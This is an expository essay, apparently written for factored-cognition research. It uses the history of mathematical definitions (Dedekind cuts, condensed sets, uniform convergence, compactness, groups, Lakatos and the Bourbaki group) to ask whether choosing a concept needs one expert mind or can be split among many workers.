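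However, the concept may not have required much insight. The same researchers argue that a program could routinely introduce "inductive set" whenever a problem defines a function step by step, as this one does. If they are right, a worker who knew that rule could have asked for the definition before anyone had seen the proof.

None of these results gives one mind an advantage over many. Haken's theorem covers every resolution proof, so a brilliant mathematician restricted to resolution would be as limited as a tree of workers. The definitions that shorten these proofs would also fit within any sensible context limit, since Cook's takes one line and Boolos's takes two or three.

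Finding such a definition still requires search. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) points out that each new definition shortens some proofs but increases the number of possible moves at every step. For a hypothetical proof of 20 steps with 10 options at each, there are 10²⁰ sequences to search. A useless definition that adds one option to each step raises this almost sevenfold, while a good one that doubles the options but halves the length of the proof lowers it to about 10¹³. Separate workers could then each try a different definition and give up after 10¹³ attempts. This would take less searching in total than using no new definition, even if only one candidate in a million were good. But it works only for definitions that a single problem is enough to test.

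## How a good definition lets later work be divided

Cook's variables and Boolos's inductive sets each shorten one proof. The definitions that mathematicians keep for generations also let people who never meet prove theorems about the same concept without knowing its construction. They need only its interface, the short list of properties that later work uses.

The word "modular" comes from software engineering, where David Parnas argued in 1972 that each part of a program should hide one decision that is likely to change. The logician Jeremy Avigad applied this idea to proofs and theories in *Modularity in mathematics* (2017). He calls a piece of mathematics modular if it consists of parts with well-defined interfaces that hide the details inside each part where possible. A theorem's interface is its statement, but a definition's interface has to list properties, because people who know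 only that an operation turns two whole numbers into a third can't tell addition from multiplication.

One of Avigad's examples uses remainders. Two whole numbers x and y are congruent modulo m if m divides their difference. Suppose they are, and the task is to show that x³ + 3x + 7 and y³ + 3y + 7 are congruent too. The direct way is to write x = y + mz, multiply everything out, and find that the two expressions differ by

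m(3y²z + 3ymz² + m²z³ + 3z).

With x³⁰ in place of x³, the calculation becomes very tedious. Avigad instead starts by proving that adding or multiplying congruent numbers gives congruent results. A polynomial is built from additions and multiplications, so the claim follows for every polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The number z appears only in the proofs of a few basic facts about division, and later proofs don't use it.

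The modular proof is no shorter if we count those basic facts, but a reader can check each fact separately and reuse it for other polynomials. Someone can also repair the proof of one fact without changing anything that relies on it. The gain in reuse can be large. For example, Euler proved that aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by a prime p when p doesn't divide a. Avigad's modern version of the proof uses only the rules that multiplication obeys in any group, so most of it also proves a theorem about every finite group.

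### Two constructions of the real numbers

No fraction squares to 2, so the fractions leave gaps on the number line. Mathematicians fill the gaps in two standard ways.

A Dedekind cut is a set of fractions that includes some fractions but not all, includes every fraction smaller than one of its members, and has no largest member. In this construction, each cut is a real number. The square root of 2 is the set of all fractions that are negative or have a square less than 2. The sum of two cuts is the set of all fractions obtained by adding a member of one to a member of the other. One cut is less than or equal to another if every member of the first is also in the second.

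The other construction uses Cauchy sequences, which are sequences of fractions whose terms eventually stay within any chosen distance of each other. Two sequences stand for the same real number if the difference between them shrinks to zero. The square root of 2 is then the sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on, together with every sequence whose difference from it shrinks to zero. Addition and multiplication work term by term.

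Both constructions produce a complete ordered field. In an ordered field, the usual rules hold for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and comparing numbers. The field is complete if every non-empty set of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound.

Completeness is proved differently for cuts and for sequences. For cuts, the least upper bound is the union of all the cuts in the set. For sequences, the proof starts with a fraction a that is not an upper bound and a fraction b that is. If their midpoint is an upper bound, it replaces b, and otherwise it replaces a. Repeating this step halves the gap each time, so the successive values of b form a Cauchy sequence, which is the least upper bound. Multiplication, by contrast, is easy for sequences but requires separate cases for negative numbers when using cuts.

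You don't need any of this to prove that 2 has a square root. Let S be the set of positive numbers whose square is less than 2. It contains 1, and 2 is an upper bound, so by completeness S has a least upper bound s.

Suppose s² < 2. Choose a positive h smaller than both 1 and (2 − s²)/(2s + 1). Then

(s + h)² = s² + h(2s + h) < s² + h(2s + 1) < 2,

so s + h belongs to S, although s was an upper bound. Now suppose s² > 2, and let h = (s² − 2)/2s. Then

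(s − h)² = s² − 2sh + h² = 2 + h² > 2,

so the positive number s − h is already an upper bound of S, although s was the least. The only possibility left is s² = 2.

The proof mentions neither cuts nor sequences, so a worker with the list of properties could write it or check it. It also shows that the existence of least upper bounds is the property that matters, because the fractions form an ordered field too, and for them the proof fails only at the step that uses a least upper bound.

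Any two complete ordered fields match number for number, so no theorem about the listed properties can hold for cuts and fail for sequences. Statements that depend on the construction can. For example, the fraction 1/3 is a member of the real number 1/2 if real numbers are cuts, but not if they are collections of sequences. A proof that used this fact would break if someone changed the construction. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) reports that mathlib builds the real numbers from Cauchy sequences, but that only a few of its files depend on that choice.

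### Topology and algebra together

Some interfaces work less well. In 1914 Felix Hausdorff defined a topological space as a collection of points with a choice of which sets of points count as open, subject to a few rules. The open sets describe which points are near one another without using distance. The definition became a foundation for much of modern mathematics, but it combines badly with algebra.

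An abelian group is a collection with an addition that obeys the usual rules, including a + b = b + a. A topological abelian group also has a topology, under which addition is continuous. Algebraists study a map between groups through its kernel, the elements it sends to zero, and its cokernel, what remains of the target if everything the map reaches counts as zero. For ordinary abelian groups, a map with zero kernel and zero cokernel is an isomorphism, meaning it has an inverse of the same kind. An abelian category is a setting where kernels and cokernels behave this well. It is also an interface, because algebraists can apply many general theorems to anything that satisfies its axioms.

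Topological abelian groups don't satisfy the axioms of an abelian category. *Lectures on Condensed Mathematics* (Scholze, 2026) gives the standard example, a map between two versions of the real numbers that sends each number to itself. The first version has the discrete topology, in which every set is open, so no number is near any other. The second has the usual topology. The map is continuous, only zero goes to zero, and it reaches every number, so its kernel and cokernel are both zero. In an abelian category, such a map would be an isomorphism. This one isn't, because its inverse is not continuous. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … approaches 0 in the usual topology but has no limit in the discrete one.

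Clausen and Scholze (2026) point out in *Condensed Mathematics and Complex Geometry* that this happens whenever one group carries two topologies and one is finer than the other. Mathematicians had found a separate remedy for each situation, and Scholze grants that it was usually clear what to do, but they lacked a single definition that worked everywhere.

### Condensed sets

Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze replaced topological spaces with condensed sets. A condensed set X specifies a collection X(S) for each test space S, rather than a list of open sets. The elements of X(S) play the role of continuous maps from S to X. The test spaces are profinite sets, which are limits of finite sets. For example, the set of all infinite strings of digits is the limit of the finite sets of n-digit strings as n grows. Another test space consists of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … and a point ∞ that they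 approach. A continuous map from this space to X is a convergent sequence in X with its limit.

Two rules make these collections fit together. A map out of two separate pieces must be the same as a pair of maps, one out of each piece. And if S is made by gluing together points of a bigger test space, a map out of S must be the same as a map out of the bigger space that agrees on the points to be glued.

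The troublesome map between the two versions of the real numbers now has a cokernel, Q. On the test space of whole numbers and ∞, the usual real numbers give all convergent sequences. The discrete ones give only the sequences that are eventually constant, since nothing else converges there. Q is what is left when eventually constant sequences count as zero:

Q(S) = {convergent sequences} / {eventually constant sequences}.

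The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is nonzero in Q, so algebra can express why the map isn't an isomorphism. On a test space with a single point, both versions give all the real numbers, so Q is zero there. Q therefore has only one point but isn't trivial, which is impossible for a topological group.

Condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, so the general theorems about abelian categories apply to them. The older work on topological spaces also remains usable, because for a large class of these spaces, including all those whose topology comes from a distance, the continuous maps between two spaces are exactly the maps between the corresponding condensed sets.

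The definition had several origins. According to Quanta Magazine's *Two Researchers Are Rebuilding Mathematics From the Ground Up* (2026), Scholze and Bhargav Bhatt defined these objects in passing in a 2013 paper, and Scholze didn't think much of them. Clausen found them independently for other reasons, moved to Bonn in 2018, and persuaded Scholze to take them seriously. In his lectures, Scholze recalls Clausen explaining to him that what had seemed "a bug" was a feature. Around the same time, Clark Barwick and his student Peter Haine arrived at a slightly different definition while trying to prove a particular result.

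This history casts doubt on the premise that choosing a concept takes one mind, because Scholze had the definition for years before another mathematician saw its use. It also casts doubt on the premise that no earlier subquestion leads to a concept, because anyone who knows topological groups can understand the question "What is the missing cokernel of this map?" But that question didn't produce the definition, which Scholze says came from a somewhat unexpected direction. The question also has more than one reasonable answer. *Condensed Mathematics* (2021) mentions a rival approach, bornological modules, which gives up some of the algebra but avoids oddities such as a non-trivial space with no points.

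The new definition spread through lectures. Scholze began teaching it in Bonn in April 2019 and posted 77 pages of notes in May. The notes end with a short proof of coherent duality, a theorem whose earlier proof was long and technical. Reading groups formed around the world. Johan Commelin, who ran one in Freiburg, told Quanta, "I don't think anybody in our group understood all the details." Some mathematicians now compare the project to Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. Scholze is not sure how widely people will use it.

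Condensed sets also weren't enough, because geometry needs a way to say which infinite sums converge. The first version of this, called "solid", fails for the real numbers because it allows sums of r₀ + r₁/2 + r₂/4 + … with any whole numbers r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and many of these don't converge in the real numbers. Clausen and Scholze needed a further notion, "liquid" vector spaces, to handle the real numbers. Scholze (2026), in *Lectures on Analytic Geometry*, calls another of their early definitions "an abandoned stepping stone". Even experts evidently choose some definitions by trying them out.

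### The work that moves to the designer

A good interface is close to what factored cognition needs. A worker can prove a theorem about real numbers from a dozen properties, which fit easily within a context limit, and other workers can prove those properties. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, describe how this worked in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which checked the main theorem about liquid vector spaces. Contributors could use the fact that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category before anyone had proved it in Lean, and they didn't need to understand the whole project.

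But someone must choose the interface before others can divide the work, and that person has to guess what the others will need. Avigad says that deciding what to hide takes mathematical judgement and remains open to revision. For example, "f(x) approaches b as x approaches a" means that f(x) comes within any given tolerance of b once x is close enough to a. This definition doesn't specify how close x must be for a given tolerance. Leaving that out makes calculus much easier to learn and use, but anyone who wants to approximate an integral on a computer needs the information and has to recover it.

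Aryal found that intermediate claims often make machine-written proofs longer. Machine-written libraries can also have many parts that are rarely reused. Asher and Pellegrino measured how much of a library's text lies in definitions and results that the rest of the library uses exactly once. The share was 61 and 51 per cent in two libraries written by AI systems, compared with 31 per cent in mathlib. But in two other AI-written libraries it was 37 and 42 per cent, about the same as in two smaller libraries written by people. They also note that finding a strong enough interface can itself require new mathematics.

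### Where interfaces leak

The main objection to dividing work this way is that experts keep using details the interface is meant to hide. Commelin and Topaz describe papers that cite the proof of a lemma instead of its statement, because the proof establishes a stronger result than the one stated. A tree of workers could handle this by having one worker report that she needs a stronger lemma and another read the old proof and state what it shows.

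Techniques are harder to pass on. In combinatorics, people often prove a theorem about networks by reducing it to networks that are connected in some strong sense. The objects, the meaning of "connected" and the way the pieces join all vary, and Commelin and Topaz doubt that any single theorem could cover every case. A worker given every proved theorem would still lack the technique. Someone could write it down as advice with examples, but the worker would have to learn to use it within her hour.

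Knowing a construction can also suggest a proof. The argument from completeness shows that 2 has a square root but doesn't give any of its digits. Someone who remembers how Cauchy sequences yield least upper bounds might think of repeatedly halving the interval from 1 to 2, which gives as many digits as she likes. This method uses only arithmetic and comparison, so it stays within the interface, but nothing in the list of properties suggests it.

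Avigad mostly discusses what mathematicians write down, such as definitions, theorems and proofs. He suggests that methods and intuitions may be modular too, because two people can do algebra in different ways and still follow the same proof, but he doesn't claim to have shown it. That leaves open whether an expert must hold everything in mind at once. Scholze found the proof about liquid vector spaces even though, as he wrote, he was "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'" while looking for it.

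## How continuity, compactness and group got their definitions

The definitions of continuity, compactness and group each took several people decades to settle, so their histories test the premise that choosing a concept requires one person who understands the whole field. The result depends largely on why each definition changed. If a mathematician changed a definition because one proof had failed, a worker who saw only that proof might have done the same.

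### Continuity and Cauchy's sum theorem

In the eighteenth century, Euler called a curve continuous if a single formula described all of it. By that standard the graph of 1/x is continuous, although it breaks at zero, while an unbroken curve that follows y = −x left of zero and y = x right of it is not continuous.

In 1817 Bernard Bolzano, who worked in Bohemia largely cut off from other mathematicians, needed a different notion of continuity for a proof. He wanted to show, without relying on a picture of a curve crossing a line, that a continuous function that is negative at one point and positive at another must be zero somewhere between them. He called f continuous at x if f(x + ω) − f(x) becomes smaller than any given quantity once ω is small enough. His proof also used the existence of least upper bounds, which guarantees that 2 has a square root. Raman-Sundström (2010), in *A pedagogical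 history of compactness*, credits his proof of that property with the first real account of a limiting process.

Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a similar definition in his textbook of 1821: an infinitely small change in x produces an infinitely small change in f(x). In the same book he claimed that when a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous too. Write s(x) for the sum, sₙ(x) for the sum of the first n terms, and rₙ(x) for the remainder. A small step h then changes the sum by

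s(x + h) − s(x) = [sₙ(x + h) − sₙ(x)] + rₙ(x + h) − rₙ(x).

The bracket is small when h is small, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. The remainders are small when n is large, because the series converges. So the whole change seems small.

In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel remarked that the theorem suffers exceptions, and gave a series of sines as an example. Cauchy later discussed a close relative of it:

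s(x) = sin x + (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 + …

Every term is continuous, and the series converges for every real number x. Between 0 and 2π its sum is (π − x)/2. At x = 0 every term is zero, so the sum is 0. But the sum is about 1.57 at x = 0.01 and about −1.57 at x = −0.01, so it jumps at zero.

Cauchy's proof fails at its claim about remainders. The remainder rₙ(0) is always zero, so the proof only needs rₙ(h) to be small. For any fixed h, rₙ(h) becomes small as n grows. But the proof must fix n before h, because the size of h that keeps the bracket small depends on n. After 10 terms, the remainder at h = 0.1 is 0.58. After 100 terms, the remainder at h = 0.01 is 0.62, and it stays near 0.62 as n grows further with h = 1/n. So for every n, some points close to zero still have a large remainder.

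The repair is to require uniform convergence, which is exactly what this step needs. A series converges uniformly if, for any tolerance, there is a single n beyond which the remainders stay below the tolerance at every x. Cauchy's proof then works, because he can first choose n so that both remainders are below a third of the tolerance, and then choose h so that the bracket is also below a third.

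Philipp Seidel found the missing condition in 1847 in much this way. He reasoned that since the theorem was false, its proof must contain a hidden assumption, and he searched the proof for it. George Stokes found a related condition at about the same time. Seidel's question, what the proof assumes, uses only words Cauchy had, and the proof and the series both fit on a page. A worker with an hour could reasonably have received it as a subquestion. This is strong evidence against the premise that no question in the old vocabulary leads to a new concept.

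Still, Seidel posed his question 21 years after Abel's example, and hardly anyone asked it in between, though it was easy to state. Abel was working on power series, whose terms are multiples of 1, x, x² and so on. He proved the continuity he needed for those, so he had little reason to find out what had gone wrong in general.

Karl Weierstrass reached uniform convergence through a different question, which was when one can differentiate an infinite series term by term. To answer it, he first had to know when the series gives a continuous function. Viertel (2020), in *The development of the concept of uniform convergence in Karl Weierstrass’s lectures*, finds the first verifiable trace of the idea in a course Weierstrass taught at a Berlin trade institute in 1861. The article dated 1841 that historians often cite instead was not published until 1894, after revisions of unknown extent, and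 it uses a sign for absolute value that doesn't appear in his students' notes until the late 1860s. As far as Viertel knows, Weierstrass never referred explicitly to Cauchy's theorem or to Seidel and Stokes. Two separate lines of work therefore led to the same concept, which suggests that the problems did much to determine it.

### What Cauchy meant by "always"

Historians still disagree about whether Cauchy's theorem was false. According to nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, Joseph Fourier already knew of such series, and Cauchy denied that they were counterexamples because they did not converge everywhere. This is puzzling because the series of sines converges at every real number.

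In 1853 Cauchy published the theorem again with an apparently stronger condition. He required the sum of the terms from n up to any later point to be "always" (*toujours*) infinitely small when n is infinitely large. He then tested the series of sines at x = 1/n, found a remainder of about 0.62, and concluded that the series failed the condition. Many historians take the new condition to be uniform convergence, which he had overlooked in 1821.

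Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, argue that Cauchy was thinking of infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive fraction. If x can only be an ordinary number, the word "always" adds nothing, since the theorem already required convergence at every such x. But if n is infinitely large, 1/n is an infinitesimal, and the series of sines fails to converge at x = 1/n. In Abraham Robinson's theory of infinitesimals, developed in the 1960s, convergence at these extra points amounts to uniform convergence. Bascelli and colleagues openly advocate infinitesimals, but their reading explains why Cauchy substituted 1/n for x, which is hard to make sense of otherwise. They leave open whether he changed his condition in 1853 or only clarified it.

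If Cauchy already had infinitesimals in mind in 1821, he and Abel took the same sentence to cover different numbers, and a worker given only that sentence could not have decided whether it was true. Dividing a proof into lemmas depends on everyone understanding the statements in the same way, and in the 1820s mathematicians may not yet have agreed on what the words meant.

### Two definitions of compactness

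Compactness started as a property of closed intervals, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included. Weierstrass proved that a continuous function on such an interval has a largest value. The endpoints are necessary because the function f(x) = x has no largest value on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. His proof relies on the fact that every sequence in a closed interval has a subsequence that converges to a point of the interval. Mathematicians now call a space with this property sequentially compact.

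Eduard Heine proved another theorem about closed intervals in 1872. If a function is continuous on one, a single step size h keeps its changes below a given tolerance everywhere on the interval. Émile Borel isolated the fact behind such arguments in his thesis of 1894. Suppose infinitely many smaller intervals cover a closed interval, so that every point is strictly inside at least one of them. Then finitely many of them already cover it. (Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet had proved Heine's theorem in lectures in 1852, with a more explicit use of covers, but the notes appeared only in 1904. Pierre Cousin generalized Borel's result in 1895, and most people credit Henri Lebesgue.)

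Mathematicians moved beyond intervals because they had begun to treat whole functions as points of a space. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions x, x², x³, … have values between 0 and 1. But no subsequence of them converges to a continuous function, because the values shrink to 0 for every x below 1 and stay at 1 when x is 1. In the 1880s Giulio Ascoli and Cesare Arzelà worked out what extra condition guarantees a convergent subsequence. In 1890 Giuseppe Peano used this kind of argument to show that certain differential equations have solutions. He constructed better and better approximations and extracted a subsequence that converges to a solution.

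Maurice Fréchet wanted to extend Weierstrass's theorem about largest values to abstract spaces. In his 1906 thesis he introduced spaces in which any two points have a distance, now called metric spaces, and called a set compact if each of its infinite subsets has a limit point. He also tried to cover spaces without a distance, but did not succeed. His adviser, Jacques Hadamard, had suggested in 1905 that he think in terms of neighbourhoods. Hausdorff's topological spaces of 1914 made that possible, but Hausdorff also defined compactness by limit points, and that definition remained standard through the 1920s. Raman-Sundström credits Pavel Alexandroff and Pavel Urysohn, who were in close contact with Fréchet, with the general definition used today, in which a space is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets already do.

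In a metric space, the definition by open covers agrees with the definition by sequences. Suppose first that every open cover contains a finite cover, and that some sequence has no convergent subsequence. Then each point has a small ball around it that the sequence enters only finitely many times. Finitely many of these balls cover the space, so the sequence has only finitely many terms, which is impossible.

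Now suppose that every sequence has a convergent subsequence, and take any open cover. There is a radius r such that every ball of radius r fits inside one set of the cover. If not, for every n some ball of radius 1/n fits inside no set of the cover. A subsequence of the centres converges to a point, which lies in an open set of the cover, and that set contains all the later balls in the subsequence, which is a contradiction. Finitely many balls of radius r also cover the space, since otherwise we could keep choosing points at least r apart, and such a sequence has no convergent subsequence. Each of these balls fits inside a set of the cover, so finitely many of those sets cover the space.

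Both halves of the second argument use distances, and in spaces without a distance, neither definition implies the other. One of Raman-Sundström's examples is the space of all functions from the interval [0,1] to itself, where functions converge if their values converge at every x. This space is compact but not sequentially compact. To see why it isn't sequentially compact, let fₙ(x) be the nth binary digit of x. For any subsequence of these functions, some x has digits that alternate between 0 and 1 at the chosen positions, so the values at that x don't converge.

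Her other example continues the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … with a new number ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, through every position whose predecessors would fit in one infinite list. This space is sequentially compact because every sequence of positions has a subsequence that never decreases, and that subsequence converges to the first position that none of its terms exceeds. But the space is not compact. For each position α, the set of all positions before α is open. Together these sets cover the space, but any finite number of them leave out the largest α used to define them.

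Andrey Tychonoff's theorem gave mathematicians a strong reason to prefer open covers. He proved in the 1930s that a product of compact spaces is always compact, however many spaces it combines. The space of functions from [0,1] to itself is such a product, with one copy of [0,1] for each x. Every copy is sequentially compact, but the binary digits show that the product isn't, so the theorem is false for the older definition. It also has consequences far from topology. For example, if four colours suffice for every finite part of an infinite map, they suffice for the whole map. (Generalized sequences, called nets and filters, later gave definitions that do match the one by covers.)

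Fréchet knew the subject as well as anyone in 1906, yet later mathematicians replaced his definition of compactness. This supports the view that a concept's value shows only later, but it weakens the case for a single expert mind, since even he didn't pick the best definition in advance. In old age he wrote that he had "completely forgotten the reasons for my choice" of the word "compact".

### An early definition of a group

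Évariste Galois studied which permutations of the solutions of an equation preserve the algebraic relations between them. He died in 1832, aged 20. *Historical and other Remarks on Hidden Symmetries* recounts that Joseph Liouville published Galois's work in 1846, and that by 1870 mathematicians had absorbed it well enough for Camille Jordan to write a treatise almost entirely about groups. Throughout this period, "group" normally meant a collection of permutations.

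In 1854 Arthur Cayley proposed a more general definition of a group. He considered a finite collection of symbols with an associative multiplication, so that (ab)c = a(bc), and with a symbol 1 that changes nothing. Multiplying the whole collection by any one of its symbols must give the same collection back. *Die Klassifikation der Gruppen bis zur Ordnung p^5* (2018) explains that instead of studying permutations, Cayley asked what structure permutations, numbers and matrices can share. For example, turning a square by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees gives a group of four elements. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3, multiplied modulo 5, form the same group under other names, with 2 in place of the quarter turn. The numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7, multiplied modulo 8, form a different group, because each multiplied by itself gives 1. Cayley showed that there are no other groups of four elements.

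Few people took up Cayley's 1854 definition of a group. One likely reason is that it saved hardly any work at the time. A general definition is useful when people want the same theorem about several kinds of example, but nearly all the interesting theorems then were about permutations. Any finite group can also be treated as a group of permutations of its own elements, since multiplying them all by one element rearranges them, so every theorem about finite permutation groups already had a version for Cayley's finite groups.

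Sources also disagree about how abstract his definition was. *Galois Groups in the work of Mira Fernandes* (2011) treats it as the definition of a finite abstract group, while *Undergraduate algebra in nineteenth-century Oxford* (2017) calls it "by no means abstract" and dates anything like an abstract group to the end of the century.

By then groups had also appeared in other parts of mathematics. In 1870 Leopold Kronecker wrote down rules for finite commutative groups because the same pattern kept appearing in number theory. Felix Klein used groups of motions to organize geometry in 1872. In 1882 Heinrich Weber and Walther von Dyck each published a definition. Weber's was in a paper on number theory. Von Dyck, a pupil of Klein, started with the group generated by a few operations with no relations between them, which he called the most general group, and got other groups by imposing relations.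 For example, one operation a with the relation a⁴ = 1 gives the rotations of a square. Von Dyck evidently knew Cayley's idea, since his article, written in German, opens with an English quotation from a paper Cayley published in 1878, as *The theory of one-relator groups* (2025) notes.

Weber's 1882 definition covered only finite groups. It required that b = c whenever ab = ac or ba = ca. In a finite collection, this ensures that every element has an inverse, because multiplying the elements by a must produce every element, including 1. An infinite collection can satisfy the rule without having inverses. The whole numbers from 0 upwards satisfy it for addition, but none of them can be added to 3 to give 0. Weber later extended the notion to infinite groups, for which the definition has to require inverses separately.

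A tree of workers could have produced Cayley's definition of a group in 1854, but if the workers had judged it by the theorems it simplified, they would probably have discarded it. They would have been right about the mathematics of 1854. To do better, they would have had to store the definition and reconsider it whenever a new kind of example turned up, which does not obviously require one mind that knows everything.

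### Lakatos and the use of failed proofs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned histories like that of uniform convergence into a theory. His *Proofs and Refutations*, which appeared as a book in 1976, is a dialogue between a teacher and students about Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, then

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

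The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Cauchy. The first step is to remove one face and stretch the rest flat, as if it were rubber. Since one face is gone, it remains to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. The next step is to cut every face into triangles by drawing diagonals. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The last step is to remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face, so the total again doesn't change. For the last triangle it is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so it was also 1 for the flat network.

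A student then brings in a picture frame, a solid with a square hole through it. With mitred corners it has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F = 0. One reaction is to deny that the frame is a polyhedron and change the definition to exclude it. Another is to retreat to safer solids, such as those without dents, much as Abel retreated to power series. Lakatos preferred to test every step of the proof on the counterexample. The frame fails at the stretching step, because it can't lie flat even with one face removed. Making this step a condition gives a new concept, solids that can be flattened once a face is removed, and a theorem about them.

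A small cube glued to the middle of a larger cube's top face reveals another hidden assumption. This solid has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, so vertices minus edges plus faces equals 3. It can be flattened after a suitable face is removed, but one of its faces is a ring. Cutting the ring from its inner edge to its outer edge leaves it in one piece, so the cut adds an edge without adding a face. The theorem therefore also requires faces without holes.

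Lakatos called these proof-generated concepts, and he gave uniform convergence as another example. There, Cauchy's theorem is the original conjecture, Abel's series is the counterexample, and the claim about remainders is the faulty step. The method suits factored cognition well because a proof already divides a conjecture into smaller claims, and a different worker can test each claim on the counterexample. The worker whose claim fails reports what would have made it true, and that report is a first draft of the definition. Someone still has to find the counterexample and notice unwritten assumptions, but neither task clearly requires knowledge of a whole field.

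Critics of Lakatos usually complain that he rearranged history to fit his method. The students in his dialogue discover in an afternoon what took mathematicians decades, and much of the actual history is in the footnotes. Weierstrass doesn't fit the method, since he apparently reached uniform convergence without examining Cauchy's failed proof. And if the infinitesimal reading of Cauchy is correct for his 1821 theorem, Abel's series refuted an interpretation of it that Cauchy did not share. Seidel is still a good example of the method, but he doesn't show that mathematics usually develops this way.

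Many concepts also did not come from a failed proof. Fréchet defined compactness while extending a true theorem, and Cayley defined groups after noticing a resemblance between things that already worked. Hadari and Koberda cite the philosopher Fenner Tanswell, who builds on Lakatos but describes a broader process in which mathematicians refine, reorganize and sometimes replace concepts as their needs change. Tanswell's account fits compactness and groups better, but it gives a worker much less guidance than the instruction "find the step that fails".

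### How much each contributor had to know

Mathematicians developed all three definitions largely in response to particular problems. Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026) likewise says that Weierstrass and his colleagues turned to formal definitions to deal with specific questions about functions. It also quotes David Hilbert's 1905 remark that scientists should first find comfortable rooms to wander around in and strengthen the foundations only when they show signs of giving way. Mathematicians could see that Cauchy's theorem had a problem without surveying all of analysis.

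So the premise about one mind is false if it means that one person must choose the finished definition. A weaker version still holds, because everyone who made a successful change was an expert with years of training. Fréchet knew Weierstrass's theorem and the work of Ascoli and Arzelà, and Hadamard advised him. Von Dyck learned from Klein, whom Cayley had influenced. An HCH worker, by contrast, has an hour and a page of notes. Written notes did carry some of this knowledge, since Weierstrass's ideas spread largely through his students' lecture notes, but their readers were mathematicians too.

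It is hard to tell how much of their training these people needed for the steps we remember. Some of the delay also came from bad luck or poor communication, such as Bolzano's isolation and the 52 years that Dirichlet's lectures went unpublished. A tree with a good shared memory would avoid much of that. Seidel's step looks small enough for a worker who receives the proof and the counterexample together. Fréchet's looks much harder to assign to a worker, because he had to see that a theorem about intervals and a difficulty with sequences of functions belonged to the same subject when nobody had yet presented the two together.

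## How the Bourbaki group chose definitions by committee

Fréchet, Cayley and Weierstrass arrived at their definitions while working on their own problems, but in 1934 about ten young French mathematicians began meeting to choose definitions together. Two of them, Henri Cartan and André Weil, taught calculus at Strasbourg from a textbook they disliked, and the group planned to write a better one. They took the pen name Nicolas Bourbaki in 1935, and the textbook grew into the *Éléments de mathématique*, a treatise on a large part of basic mathematics in which nobody signed his contribution. Because they had to agree on every page and kept their drafts and minutes, they left unusually good evidence about whether choosing concepts requires a single mind.

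### From first report to print

Armand Borel, who was a member for twenty years, admits that his memoir is subjective, but it largely agrees with the archives. Krömer (2006) uses the group's papers to reconstruct the steps it followed by the 1950s, in *La « machine de Grothendieck » se fonde-t-elle seulement sur des vocables métamathématiques ?*. The members picked a subject and asked one of them to report on its main results and methods. After discussing the report, they divided the material into chapters, and another member wrote a first draft.

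The draft then went to a congress. The group usually held three a year, each lasting a week or two, with about seven hours of discussion a day. One member read the text aloud line by line, and anyone could interrupt. *Twenty-Five Years with Nicolas Bourbaki, 1949–1973* (Borel, 1998) describes the first evening Borel attended as "two or three monologues shouted at top voice". The members often criticized the draft severely, agreed on a new plan and asked somebody else to write the next version. They might then decide that they preferred the old plan, so successive drafts sometimes alternated between two approaches.

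A chapter could go through six or more drafts, and Krömer found that some subjects reached ten. Publication required every member's agreement. When the group judged a text ready, or had grown tired of it, Jean Dieudonné wrote the final version. The first chapters on topology took almost four years. The group published a summary of results on set theory in 1939, but the chapters themselves appeared only between 1954 and 1957. Much of the work led to nothing. Weil wrote more than 260 pages on manifolds and Lie groups using a notion of "nearby points", and Roger Godement added about 150, but Bourbaki never published anything on the idea.

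### Concepts the group found and concepts it selected

Topology is the best place to look for concepts that came out of the meetings. The group wanted to define convergence without relying on sequences, which aren't enough to determine whether some spaces are compact. The historian Leo Corry writes in *Nicolas Bourbaki* that these discussions led to filters, which are collections of sets that specify what counts as close to a limit. The others encouraged Cartan to publish them under his own name in 1937. Judging by the published record, Cartan came up with filters himself, in response to the group's problem.

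Weil's uniform spaces, from the same year, came out of his own research on topological groups. Heine's theorem, that a single step size works for a continuous function across a whole closed interval, involves comparing nearness at different points. A topology describes nearness at each point separately, so it can't express that comparison. The comparison is possible with a distance, or in a topological group, where "x is close to y" may mean that x − y lies in a chosen neighbourhood of zero, wherever x and y are. Weil's definition covers both cases. He brought it to Bourbaki, and they built it into the treatise.

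In other cases the members chose among existing concepts. Alexandroff and Urysohn had defined compactness by open covers in the 1920s, but Saunders Mac Lane, one of the founders of category theory, thought that mathematicians did not settle on the definition until Bourbaki insisted on it in 1940. Bourbaki's orderly progression from groups to rings and fields followed Bartel van der Waerden's German algebra textbook. Dieudonné recalled graduating from the École Normale barely knowing what a group was. The members also gave mathematicians many everyday terms, including "injective", "surjective" and "bijective", and the sign ∅ for the empty set.

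Cartan wrote that there is "no general rule" for judging which axioms are interesting. He thought the judgment took a thorough understanding of existing theories, a critical look at the open problems, or a flash of intuition. This somewhat supports the claim that experts choose concepts using knowledge they can't put into notes. But the group also had a rule anyone could apply, which was to choose the degree of generality most useful to people in other fields. Borel reports that they often discarded refinements that seemed to please only specialists.

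Bourbaki still made mistakes. The group based its theory of integration on a class of topological spaces that didn't suit probability theory, and later had to add a chapter. It took an outsider to see the problem early. Paul Halmos had already expressed strong reservations about the choice in a 1953 review.

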